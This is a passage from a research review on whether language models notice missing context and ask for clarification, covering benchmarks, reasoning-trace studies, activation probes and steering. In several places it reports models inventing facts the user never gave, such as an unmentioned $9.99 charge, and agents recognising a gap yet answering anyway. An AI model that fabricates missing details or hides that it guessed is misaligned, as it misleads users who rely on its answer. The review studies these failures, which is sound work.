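Writing clarifications and sampling answers at every step would make an agent slow and expensive. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, instead uses only a prompt to separate uncertainty about the request from confidence in the action. Before each action, the agent writes down its request uncertainty $u$, where 0 means the goal is fully specified, 0.5 means it leaves open something the user probably cares about, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then states its confidence that its chosen action will help. If $u$ is at least 0.5, the prompt requires the agent to ask for clarification.

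Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail such as a colour or the place to put a mug. An agent that asked about an incomplete task received the full instruction. The F1 score for asking, averaged over five models including GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.7, was 0.46 on shopping tasks and 0.68 on household tasks. The scores were 0.18 and 0.39 for agents that reported only a single confidence, and 0.21 and 0.50 for agents that could also see their past confidence.

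These gains are less impressive than they look. Because half the tasks were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. Its accuracy would be only 50%, so accuracy is the more informative measure. With the split, accuracy ranged from 62% to 76% on household tasks, so the models distinguished incomplete tasks to some extent. On shopping tasks it ranged from 21% to 72%, and only two of the five models beat 50%. The prompt for the split also contained lengthy encouragement to look for open choices, while the comparison prompts mentioned clarification only briefly. Some of the improvement may come from that encouragement rather than from separating the two numbers.

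The extra instructions also reduced average task success across all the benchmarks, from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with the split. Matsnev attributes this to agents spending their reasoning on whether the goal was complete. The drop was sometimes much larger. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked about 93% of incomplete goals, but its success rate was 23%, compared with 54% when it reported only confidence. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 gave similar average F1 scores, but raising it to 0.75 reduced them to 0.29 and 0.50.

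### Confidence and answerability as separate signals

Evidence that confidence and answerability are different signals within the same model would also support this view, but researchers don't always mean the same thing by "answerable". *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses it for questions that the model gets right when it always picks the most probable next word. By that definition, the parcel question without a weight is answerable if the model answers 6 euros and the parcel happens to cost that much. The paper's score, based on how strongly the model's internal layers favour "Yes" when the model is asked if it can answer, mainly measures what the model knows.

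Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, calls a question answerable if it has a determinate answer. He gave five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, a set that mixes ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. He then sorted the questions into answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

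For each model, Wagner trained simple classifiers on two sources of information. One was output confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the answer's words and the entropy of its first word. The other was the model's hidden state (its activations) at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Source | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
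|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence was a weak indicator of whether a question was answerable, and it was no better in larger models. On Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. The answerability score averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups. A confidence threshold therefore treats unanswerable questions much like answerable ones that the model gets wrong, while the answerability score separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, whether or not the model answers correctly.

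That grouping could come from the training labels, since both kinds of answerable question had the same label. Wagner checked this by retraining the classifier without any wrongly answered questions. The retrained classifier still separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

His other controls weaken the result considerably. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a question contains, reached 0.87 on the same data without a language model. Much of the near-perfect score may therefore come from differences in vocabulary between philosophical and factual questions. When the models were asked directly whether they could answer correctly, their responses scored between 0.59 and 0.88, so some of them could report part of the signal.

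To reduce the effect of wording, Wagner used 500 questions with false premises and 500 ordinary ones from CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum. The bag-of-words score dropped to 0.59, and scores for hidden-state probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.78, depending on the model and the type of probe. Classifiers trained on output confidence stayed near chance, at 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the models whether the premise was false gave 0.43 to 0.67. The internal signal is therefore real but moderate, and the figures of 0.97 to 0.99 depended heavily on the SelfAware questions.

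Even a moderate signal changed behaviour usefully. When told to point out false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound ones. When Wagner gave that instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious, the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. It missed more false premises, but the share of its challenges that were warranted rose from 56% to 75%. When the same share of questions was chosen at random, it challenged 26% of false premises and 20% of sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

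Wagner also tested a rule under which the model answers only if confidence and answerability each pass a threshold. He required statistical evidence that the model would answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and give at most half of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two-threshold rule met both limits. The test set had only 16 correct answers, of which this rule kept 12, a confidence threshold alone kept 5, and a single score learned from both signals kept 13. The two-threshold rule met the limits on only two of the five models, so the experiment supports using both signals more strongly than it supports this way of combining them.

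This evidence applies to missing private facts only by analogy. No user can supply the answer to an unanswerable philosophical question, and a question with a false premise needs correction, not more information. A model could represent that a question is philosophical, or that its premise is odd, without representing that nobody has given a parcel's weight. The models studied are also small by current standards.

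In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study something closer to missing context. They had a language model rewrite medical exam questions by removing clinical details, blurring descriptions or adding mild contradictions. Across four models and three datasets, the AUROC for detecting the altered questions was 0.32 to 0.64 for five scores based on probabilities, sampled answers or attention; 0.44 to 0.83 for asking the models about their confidence; and 0.89 to 1.00 for a probe of the hidden state. But the rewriting also changes the wording, and Wagner's bag-of-words result shows how much wording alone can reveal. Liu and colleagues caution that their probe assesses how a question is phrased, not whether the patient's medical facts are complete.

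They describe the uncertainty in these questions as aleatoric and irreducible, but their method reduces it by asking the user. In their test, they replaced questions that had high probe scores with the original versions, as if the user had supplied the missing details, and accuracy rose by about 9.5 percentage points on average. Every question in that test had been altered, so the result doesn't show how often the system would interrupt users who had already given all the details.

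## The view that models do not notice what is missing

Many researchers believe that models fail to detect missing context unless someone points it out. A measure of missing context matters most if they are right. Their evidence comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that include requests lacking a needed fact. Models usually answer these requests as though nothing were missing, and the simplest explanation is that they didn't detect the gap.

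### From several readings to absent facts

The early benchmarks had no user who could supply the missing context. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) mixes questions that a Wikipedia paragraph answers with questions that it doesn't, and the right response to the second kind is to report that there is no answer. AmbigQA (2020) uses questions with more than one reading, and a system has to match a single question to several valid answers, as Tao, Deng and colleagues explain in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026).

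ClariQ (2020) introduced clarifying questions, and CLAMBER (2024) tested whether language models could recognize an ambiguous query and write a question about it. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ClarifyMT-Bench* that both are limited to a single turn. In these datasets, the missing information is either something absent from a document or which of several meanings was intended. More recent benchmarks leave out facts that a user would have, such as a patient's history or the state where an accident happened.

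### Questions with the facts removed

AbstentionBench is the broadest of these tests. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and used them to test 20 models, all from early 2025 or earlier. Their main measure is recall, which here means the share of unanswerable questions to which a model gives no definite answer.

Only part of the benchmark concerns missing context. Twelve of the datasets have what Kirichenko and colleagues call underspecified context, meaning the question could be answered if the accompanying text said more. They class unclear requests separately, as underspecified intent, which is closer to ambiguity. Even among the twelve, some gaps are in a scientific paper or an invented world, where no user has the answer. The closest examples of missing context are MediQ, from which they deleted everything about the patient,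 and several sets of math and science problems without their opening facts.

Results on these subsets vary widely. Recall on MediQ was close to zero. But o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, declined to answer 95% or 96% of the incomplete school mathematics problems, 68% to 71% of the harder mathematics problems and 60% to 78% of the science questions, depending on how much reasoning effort the researchers allowed. It is easy to notice that a school problem is incomplete when only its last line remains ("How many does she have left?"). The format may also matter, since the school problems are open-ended and the other three sets are multiple choice. A list of options might lead a model to pick one, although Kirichenko and colleagues did not test this.

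AbstentionBench is best known for finding that reasoning training, which teaches models to write out their working, often at length, before they answer, lowered abstention by 24% on average. The figure is a drop in recall of 24 percentage points, averaged over only two pairs of models. Recall was 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, against 0.66 for Llama 3.3, the model it was built on, and 0.43 for s1.1, against 0.71 for Qwen 2.5. The reasoning model o1 scored 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69, though those two are not a matched pair. Recall barely changed with model size, at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

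Evidence from newer models on the same questions is patchy. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary versions of the same models. All were small open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from 2025. They were tested on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, some of which lack one value needed for the calculation. The reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

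The models also did worse than people. Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed responses from 83 participants, who identified unanswerable questions well above chance, though less accurately than answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" while the models had to decline in their own words.

Only scattered figures exist for larger models. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, a page of collected results, lists recall on incomplete mathematics problems as 67.9% for GPT-5.2 and 62.3% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. All three models date from late 2025, and none declined a complete problem. The recall figures fit a sample of only 53 incomplete problems (36/53 and 33/53), so I would treat them as rough. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench BBQ* lists recall between 84% and 100% for the same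 models on BBQ, whose incomplete items describe two people without revealing which one the question is about.

### Patients and clients who leave things out

Requests for advice are a more realistic test, because the person asking usually has the missing facts. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) borrow the term "premature closure" from medicine, where it means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. They tested five models, ranging from DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both spring 2026).

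The part of the study most relevant to missing context uses 181 health conversations that physicians had labelled as lacking needed context but showing no sign of danger. In one, a patient describes recurrent hand tremors and little else. A model failed if it answered without asking for clarification. GPT-5.4 failed in 73% of these conversations and DeepSeek R1 in 96%. The average failure rate across the five models was 81%.

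On another 180 conversations, which also lacked context but might have been urgent, the failure rate was only 5% to 36%. Handler and colleagues conclude that models react to explicit danger but not to missing context. That may be right, but the two rates measure different things, because a model passed on these conversations if it told the patient to get care, which it could do without noticing that any fact was missing.

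Two features of the set-up probably raised the failure rate. The standard prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions, and the label doesn't depend on whether the missing detail would have changed the advice. A second prompt, which told the models to express uncertainty when they lacked information, lowered premature closure by 4 to 8 percentage points across all 861 conversations, some of which included enough context. When the context was sufficient, the models asked for clarification or urged the patient to seek care only 3.5% of the time under either prompt, so caution caused little needless delay.

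In the same study, the researchers also removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical exam questions. Models still picked one of the remaining options 53% to 82% of the time. This is a weaker analogy to missing context because, as in the similar test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, no fact about the patient is missing. Such rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often a model abstains when the correct option is present.

 

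In October 2026, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* reported results from the same manipulation on eight newer models. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions when the right answer was among the options and on about 74% when it wasn't, so its high abstention rate was mostly general caution. Across the eight models, removing the answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points, and the change was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

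In law, a missing fact can reverse the advice. *Thomson* (2026) gives the example of a goat that injured two farmhands, in a query that omits who owns the goat and which state's law applies. The client could supply both facts. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests this kind of gap with 58 complete legal queries and 144 versions that lack something material, covering 24 US jurisdictions. Practising attorneys annotated them. A model succeeds by naming the missing elements, and the score is F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall than to precision:

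$$F_2=\frac{5\,P\,R}{4P+R}.$$

Here $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. If a model names only the missing jurisdiction in the goat case, $P=1$ and $R=0.5$, for an F2 of 0.56. If it lists four facts, including the two that matter, $P=0.5$ and $R=1$, for an F2 of 0.83. The score therefore penalizes a model less for asking for too much than for overlooking a missing fact. Even so, none of the ten frontier models in this August 2026 study scored above 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44. Some models hedged on every query, including complete ones, and others invented the missing facts without saying so.

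This test is harder than most because a model has to identify the missing fact as well as notice the gap. A model that noticed a gap but named the wrong fact could still get a low F2 score. *LexPilot* (2026) uses an easier test, which also omits essential details from Chinese civil cases but measures only whether a model tells the user that details are missing. Three models did this in only 4% to 7% of cases. In 34% to 41%, they simply predicted the verdict.

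### Conversations and searches

Testing a single reply may understate how well a model handles missing context, since a longer exchange gives it more chances to ask. Luo and colleagues built 6,120 conversations from 1,020 unclear opening requests, each continued with six kinds of simulated user. One kind answers the model's question precisely, one refuses to answer, and the others are vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. At each turn the model either asks again or answers, and it succeeds if its choice matches the reference label. Ten models, none newer than 2025, tended to answer too early and did worse as the conversations grew longer.

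The labels are debatable, though. Luo and colleagues count "Recommend a good movie" as a request that needs clarification, but many users would rather get a recommendation than a question. The labels also mix ambiguity with missing facts, so the overall accuracy doesn't show how models handle missing facts alone.

Search agents can also fill in missing information by looking it up. Tao and colleagues built DiscoBench to test whether these agents ask the user when searching cannot help. They wrote 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent must solve in several steps, and altered 463 of the steps. In most of them, they replaced an identifying detail with a description that fits several people, works or versions, while about a quarter contain a factual error instead. For each altered step, a simulated user has a clue that resolves the problem and reveals it if the agent asks a suitable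 question.

According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, the eleven models were at most about six months old at the time. With no hint that anything might be unclear, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro answered the most questions correctly (43%), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (41%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (40%). Five models also answered the same questions with every missing detail restored. Their accuracy rose by 27 to 40 percentage points, to 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The added details removed about two thirds of Gemini's errors, but only about a third of those made by the two weakest of the five, Hunyuan 3.0 and MiniMax M2.7.

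The models often detected factual errors more easily than descriptions that fit several things. Tao and colleagues suggest that an error tends to conflict with what the agent finds, whereas an agent given a vague description can follow one plausible candidate without meeting a contradiction. This fits the idea that gaps are hardest to notice when nothing the model encounters points to them.

In an October 2026 study, Wen and colleagues remove details from research questions and sort the responses of deep research agents into three categories. An agent is "unaware" if it shows no sign of recognizing that details are missing, "assumes" if it states an assumption and continues, and "asks" if it asks the user a question instead of answering. The table shows results for the questions with the most detail removed, as ranges across three benchmarks. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch date from late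 2025 and GPT-5.4 from March 2026.

| Agent | Unaware | Assumes | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 48–87% | 13–51% | 0–1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 80–93% | 6–18% | 1–2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 55–74% | 8–33% | 13–18% |

The reports' scores, which measure how well they met the original need, fell by 26% to 65%. The share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to did not change significantly, so checking the sources would not reveal the problem. One full question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42.

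But an "unaware" report is not always a failure. When Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how methotrexate treats atopic dermatitis, the question still made sense and DR Tulu's score stayed at 1.0, so there was no material gap to notice. DR Tulu also doesn't support an exchange with the user, which may help explain why it almost never asked for clarification.

### How training and grading may discourage asking

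One proposed cause is that models learn mostly from complete questions. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Tülu 3, a family of models from late 2024 whose developers released a version after each stage of training. As training went on, the models got better at declining to answer most kinds of unanswerable question, but worse at declining when the question lacked necessary context. This ability fell sharply in the stage where the model learns from example responses, and they suggest that the examples included few requests with missing context. Wen and colleagues similarly note that developers train and evaluate deep research agents on fully specified questions. The two agents trained specifically for research generally did better than GPT-5.4 on complete questions, but their performance dropped more when details were missing.

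A small experiment supports this explanation. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call that leaves out the initial rate. The training pushed the model towards how it already behaved when prompted to abstain from answering unanswerable questions. Its success rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%. This gain depended mostly on the problem being incomplete. When they restored the missing rate and repeated the training, the success rate was 46%, and training on two other complete problems gave 50% and 61%.

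The other proposed cause is grading. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) summarizes Kalai and colleagues (2025) as arguing that models make things up because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test awards 1 point for the right price and 0 for anything else. For the parcel without a weight, answering "6 euros" earns 0.7 points on average, while asking "How heavy is it?" earns none. Asking scores better only if the test awards more than 0.7 points for it or deducts more than $0.7/0.3\approx2.3$ points for a wrong price.

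Reinforcement learning can build the same incentive into the model. In a common method, the training software samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose that six of ten responses to the parcel question are "6 euros", two are "9 euros" and two ask for the weight, and that the answer key says 6 euros. Then $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.49. The correct guesses get $+0.82$, while the requests for the weight get $-1.22$, the same as the wrong price. Asking for more information also gets no reward on complete problems, where it isn't needed, so the model is never rewarded for asking.

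Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward caused the drop. They also found that letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Tsvilodub and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models with their ordinary versions is also consistent with this. But these training stages change many things at once, and nobody in these studies trained the same model twice, changing only the credit it received for asking.

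### What a silent answer leaves open

The main objection to this view is that when a model answers without mentioning missing context, that doesn't show that the model failed to notice it. Both explanations of the cause strengthen this objection, because a model that has learned never to ask would answer the same way whether or not it had noticed the gap. Most of the benchmarks score only the model's final action. Even the "detection" score in DiscoBench credits an agent only when it asks a question aimed at the right gap, so an agent that recognized the problem and guessed anyway counts as having missed it.

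Models do considerably better when given a hint that a task may be ambiguous or unanswerable. When Tao and colleagues told agents to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary, the average detection F1 of ten models rose from 45% to 65%. Li and Gu added two sentences telling Qwen3-4B to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. Its success on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 75%, while its accuracy on answerable ones barely changed (from 90.6% to 90.3%). The hint contains no information about what is missing, so the model must have been able to find the gap. It may not have looked for one without the hint, though, and a defender of the view can fairly say that this counts as failing to notice.

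Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before it answers, are more revealing. Li and Gu found that when Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing premise in its trace, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that small reasoning models typically identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their trace, then kept going. In these cases, the models identified the gap and failed afterwards.

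DiscoBench offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed got past 52% of the unclear steps, compared with 57% for those that guessed more directly and 93% for those that searched and then asked. Tao and colleagues take the repeated searches as a sign that the agent already knew of several candidates. But an agent might just as well keep searching because its earlier searches found nothing useful.

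The deep research study is the hardest to reconcile with the objection, because Wen and colleagues classified the agents' recorded reasoning as well as their final reports. Most runs on the heavily stripped questions showed no sign that the agent had recognized a gap. The automatic classifier agreed closely with human readers, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain the result. But a model need not write down everything that affects its output, so it may have noticed a missing fact that its recorded reasoning never mentions.

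## The view that models notice but answer anyway

On this view, many answers that don't mention missing context come from models that detected the gap but answered anyway. A model that prices a parcel of unknown weight at 9 euros might carry some trace in its activations that the weight is missing, and might report this if asked. The remedy would then be to get models to act on the information they already have, which is probably easier than teaching them to detect gaps.

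Whether this is right depends on what it means for a model to "know" that something is missing. Researchers use the word in at least three senses:

- **A decodable signal:** a probe can separate incomplete requests from complete ones by reading the model's activations.
- **A correct judgement:** when someone asks the model whether a request contains enough information, it gives the right answer for complete requests as well as incomplete ones.
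- **A guiding state:** something in the activations affects whether the model answers, so that changing it changes the behaviour.

A model can know in one of these senses without knowing in the others. For example, it may correctly judge whether context is missing only because the question "Is anything missing?" prompts it to check.

### Judging a question and answering it

The main behavioural evidence comes from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), which tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Of these, 425 have one reading and 575 have several. For example, the answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year. The models answered the questions in one condition, and in the other they read a description of what makes a question ambiguous and then classified each question as ambiguous or not.

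Eight of the ten models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. No model requested clarification on more than 4.9% of the same questions when asked to answer them, and seven did so on fewer than 1%. GPT-4o flagged 80% but requested clarification on 0.5%, so it must have answered nearly all the questions it judged ambiguous.

Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt made eight models ask for clarification less often and left the rate unchanged in two. With the passages, no model asked more than 2.4% of the time. A passage can't show which reading the user had in mind, but Su and Cardie suggest that models treat its presence as a sign that the question is answerable.

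The same data pose a serious problem for this view, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The last column below averages the share of ambiguous questions a model flagged and the share of clear questions it did not flag, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 59% |
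| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 55% |

Balanced accuracy is between 51% and 62% across all ten models, so much of the high hit rate reflects a tendency to answer yes. Some of the "clear" questions could have a second reading that the annotators missed, but GPT-4o also flagged 65% of the dataset's rewritten questions, each of which was meant to have a single reading.

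So the study is only weak evidence that models correctly judge which questions are ambiguous. They do call questions ambiguous more often than they ask for clarification, but it is reasonable for a model that calls most questions ambiguous not to ask every time. The models' rare clarifying questions were also poorly targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so on 4.9% of ambiguous questions and 5.4% of clear ones when it had no passages.

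The prompt also called for a direct answer, which made the models unlikely to ask for clarification. The labels don't distinguish a reply that covers several readings from one that silently picks one. The models are old (GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is among the newest), and the test concerns ambiguity, which is easier to spot than a missing fact.

### When the model brings it up itself

Reasoning traces avoid one of these problems because researchers don't have to ask the model whether something is missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the traces and mark whether the tested model had recognized that information was missing. They checked these labels against human annotation and separately recorded whether the tested model abstained in its final answer.

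Researchers trained two reasoning models on problems with missing premises, using ordinary reinforcement learning. Afterwards, a Qwen model recognized the gap in 77.8% of incomplete problems and abstained on 63.6%, while a DeepSeek model recognized it in 64.7% and abstained on 52.7%. For each model, at least 18% of the recognized gaps therefore did not lead to abstention, even though the training rewarded abstaining. In these cases the model wrote that something was missing and then answered anyway.

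But the same figures also allow for failures in which the model never noticed that information was missing. The Qwen model still failed on 36.4% of the incomplete problems, and problems where the trace showed no sign of recognition could account for up to 22.2 of those percentage points. For the DeepSeek model, they could account for up to 35.3 of 47.3 points. So "noticed but answered anyway" explains some of the failures, possibly only a minority. A recognition rate on incomplete problems also has the same weakness as a hit rate on ambiguous questions.

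The length of the reasoning traces also fits this view. The small reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested usually identified the missing item early, but they wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. People took about the same time on both kinds. A person who sees that a quantity is missing can stop, whereas these models kept looking for a way to answer.

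There is some evidence from a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took situations from the middle of agents' tasks, replaced the task description with a row of x's, and let the agent either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol took an ordinary action in 81% of responses in a simulated household, 37% in a science simulation and 95% in an online shop. Across the models tested, some responses acknowledged that the task was missing and went ahead anyway, while others acted without mentioning it. The agents could still see their earlier actions, so in some cases the next step may have seemed obvious without the task description.

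### How to read answerability from activations

A model might register a gap without ever writing about it, which is why researchers turned to probes. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, did much to establish the method. They gave models a passage and a question, where the passage sometimes lacked the answer, and trained a probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. The probe reads $h$, the activations in the model's last layer as it produces the first word of its reply, and uses fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to estimate the probability that the question is unanswerable:

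$$P(\text{unanswerable}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

They tested it on new questions, including some from other datasets.

Control probes of the same kind, trained on the model's first layer, had F1 scores of 15% to 48%. That layer represents each word before the model has combined it with the others, so it should contain little information about whether the passage answers the question.

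The table compares the last-layer probes with the models' replies across three models and three datasets. The hint told the models that a question might be unanswerable. A reply counts as a detection if the model declined to answer.

| F1 for unanswerable questions | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's replies | 6–46% | 54–92% |
| Probe of the last layer | 76–90% | 77–90% |

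This is some of the best evidence for the view. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered most of the unanswerable questions, yet the probe could identify these questions as unanswerable. The hint greatly changed the replies but barely changed what the probe could detect, as one would expect if the models already had the information but weren't using it. However, the hint also lowered the F1 score for answers to answerable questions by 8.3% on average.

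These models are from 2022 and 2023. A gap in a passage also differs somewhat from missing context, because the model can compare the question with the passage.

### Mathematics problems with missing conditions

Mathematics problems are closer to the parcel case. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models still correctly abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable test problems.

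The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing information, such as a handling charge of $9.99 that the problem never mentioned. Other times they kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), often returning to the same difficulty. The weakest model abstained on 17% of the problems, made up an answer to 28% and never finished 55%, so most of its failures don't fit the view that models answer anyway.

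To test what the models knew while they were reasoning, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces at intermediate points and asked for a final answer. The models could correctly answer "I don't know" in more than half of the never-ending traces, and in a smaller but notable share of those that had ended in an invented answer. To check that these abstentions weren't lucky, they also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. But that request tells the models that the problem is unanswerable, so a correct explanation shows only that a model can find the flaw once it knows there is one. This is a weaker result than correctly judging whether the problem can be answered.

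They also trained probes on activations from throughout the reasoning. Probe accuracy rose as the models worked, passing 80% by the end for most models. On the full traces, AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on the kind of problem used for training and 0.87 to 0.97 on another set. This is good evidence of a decodable signal, but not necessarily of anything hidden, because a probe could be picking up what the model has just written, such as a sentence saying that a price is missing.

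### Does the signal carry over to other gaps?

A probe trained on one dataset may learn a quirk of that dataset. Wagner's probes, for instance, got near-perfect scores partly because of differences in vocabulary. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues ran the most careful test of this so far in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026). They used six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe couldn't rely on the model's own comments.

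The six datasets cover three kinds of unanswerable question, with two datasets for each: mathematics problems that lack information, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

Probes transferred well between datasets of the same kind. A probe trained on one of the two mathematics datasets and tested on the other had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97, and the range for the two passage datasets was 0.77 to 0.90. Vocabulary doesn't explain this, since a bag-of-words classifier scored 44 to 72 points lower than the probes on these four datasets. In one mathematics dataset and one passage dataset, each unanswerable item is a slightly altered copy of an answerable one, and the bag-of-words classifier scored at or below chance on both.

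Probes transferred erratically between different kinds of gap. Between mathematics and one of the passage sets, AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and the direction of transfer. Probes trained on one set of unknowable questions were close to chance on one of the mathematics sets, at 0.46 to 0.57. Models may therefore represent unknowable questions separately from questions with missing information, but the difference shrank or disappeared in some models after Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the signal that vocabulary could predict. They treat the issue as unresolved.

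So it seems well established that models of this size have a decodable signal for a missing quantity in a single question. There is less reason to think that models have one general signal for missing context, which a probe trained on math problems could also detect in a patient's history or a legal query.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

People often supply facts over several messages. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals one part of a task at a time, so they knew which message made the task solvable. They tested four of the models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

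Probes trained on single questions failed on these conversations. In 74% to 98% of them, the probes indicated too early that the information was sufficient, by 1.3 to 2.3 messages on average. In three of the four models, probes on the middle and later layers, which had worked best on single questions, had an AUROC of only 0.20 to 0.55. At the low end of that range, the probe's score tended to be higher for complete tasks than for incomplete ones.

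Training new probes on conversations raised the AUROC to about 0.93. But the word classifier reached 0.91 using only the user's messages. A message's relative position in the conversation gave 0.93 by itself, because later messages are more likely to complete the task. When the researchers compared only messages with the same number in the sequence, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and the word classifier 0.79.

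The activations therefore contain information about whether the task is complete, but this is weak evidence that the model has worked this out. The activations encode the words of the conversation, and the words alone predict whether the task is complete nearly as well. The model may also compute whether it has enough information, in a way the test can't distinguish from encoding the words, but these results don't support that claim.

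### Whether the signal guides behaviour

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model does use it, researchers have to change the information and see whether the model's output changes.

Slobodkin and colleagues did this by erasing the signal. They altered the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe could recover answerability from them. On one model and one dataset, the F1 score of the model's replies on unanswerable questions fell from 50 to 31. The model had therefore been using something in that part of its activations. The erasure also slightly reduced exact-match accuracy on answerable questions, from 87% to 82%.

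Another approach is to strengthen the signal. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones. This gives a direction $v$ in the space of activations. They added it to the model's activations as it processed a new question:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{unanswerable}}-\bar h_{\text{answerable}},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

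With $\alpha=2$, two models abstained on average on 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones. With $\alpha=-2$, they abstained on 19% and 2%. The direction controls abstention, which is evidence of a guiding state.

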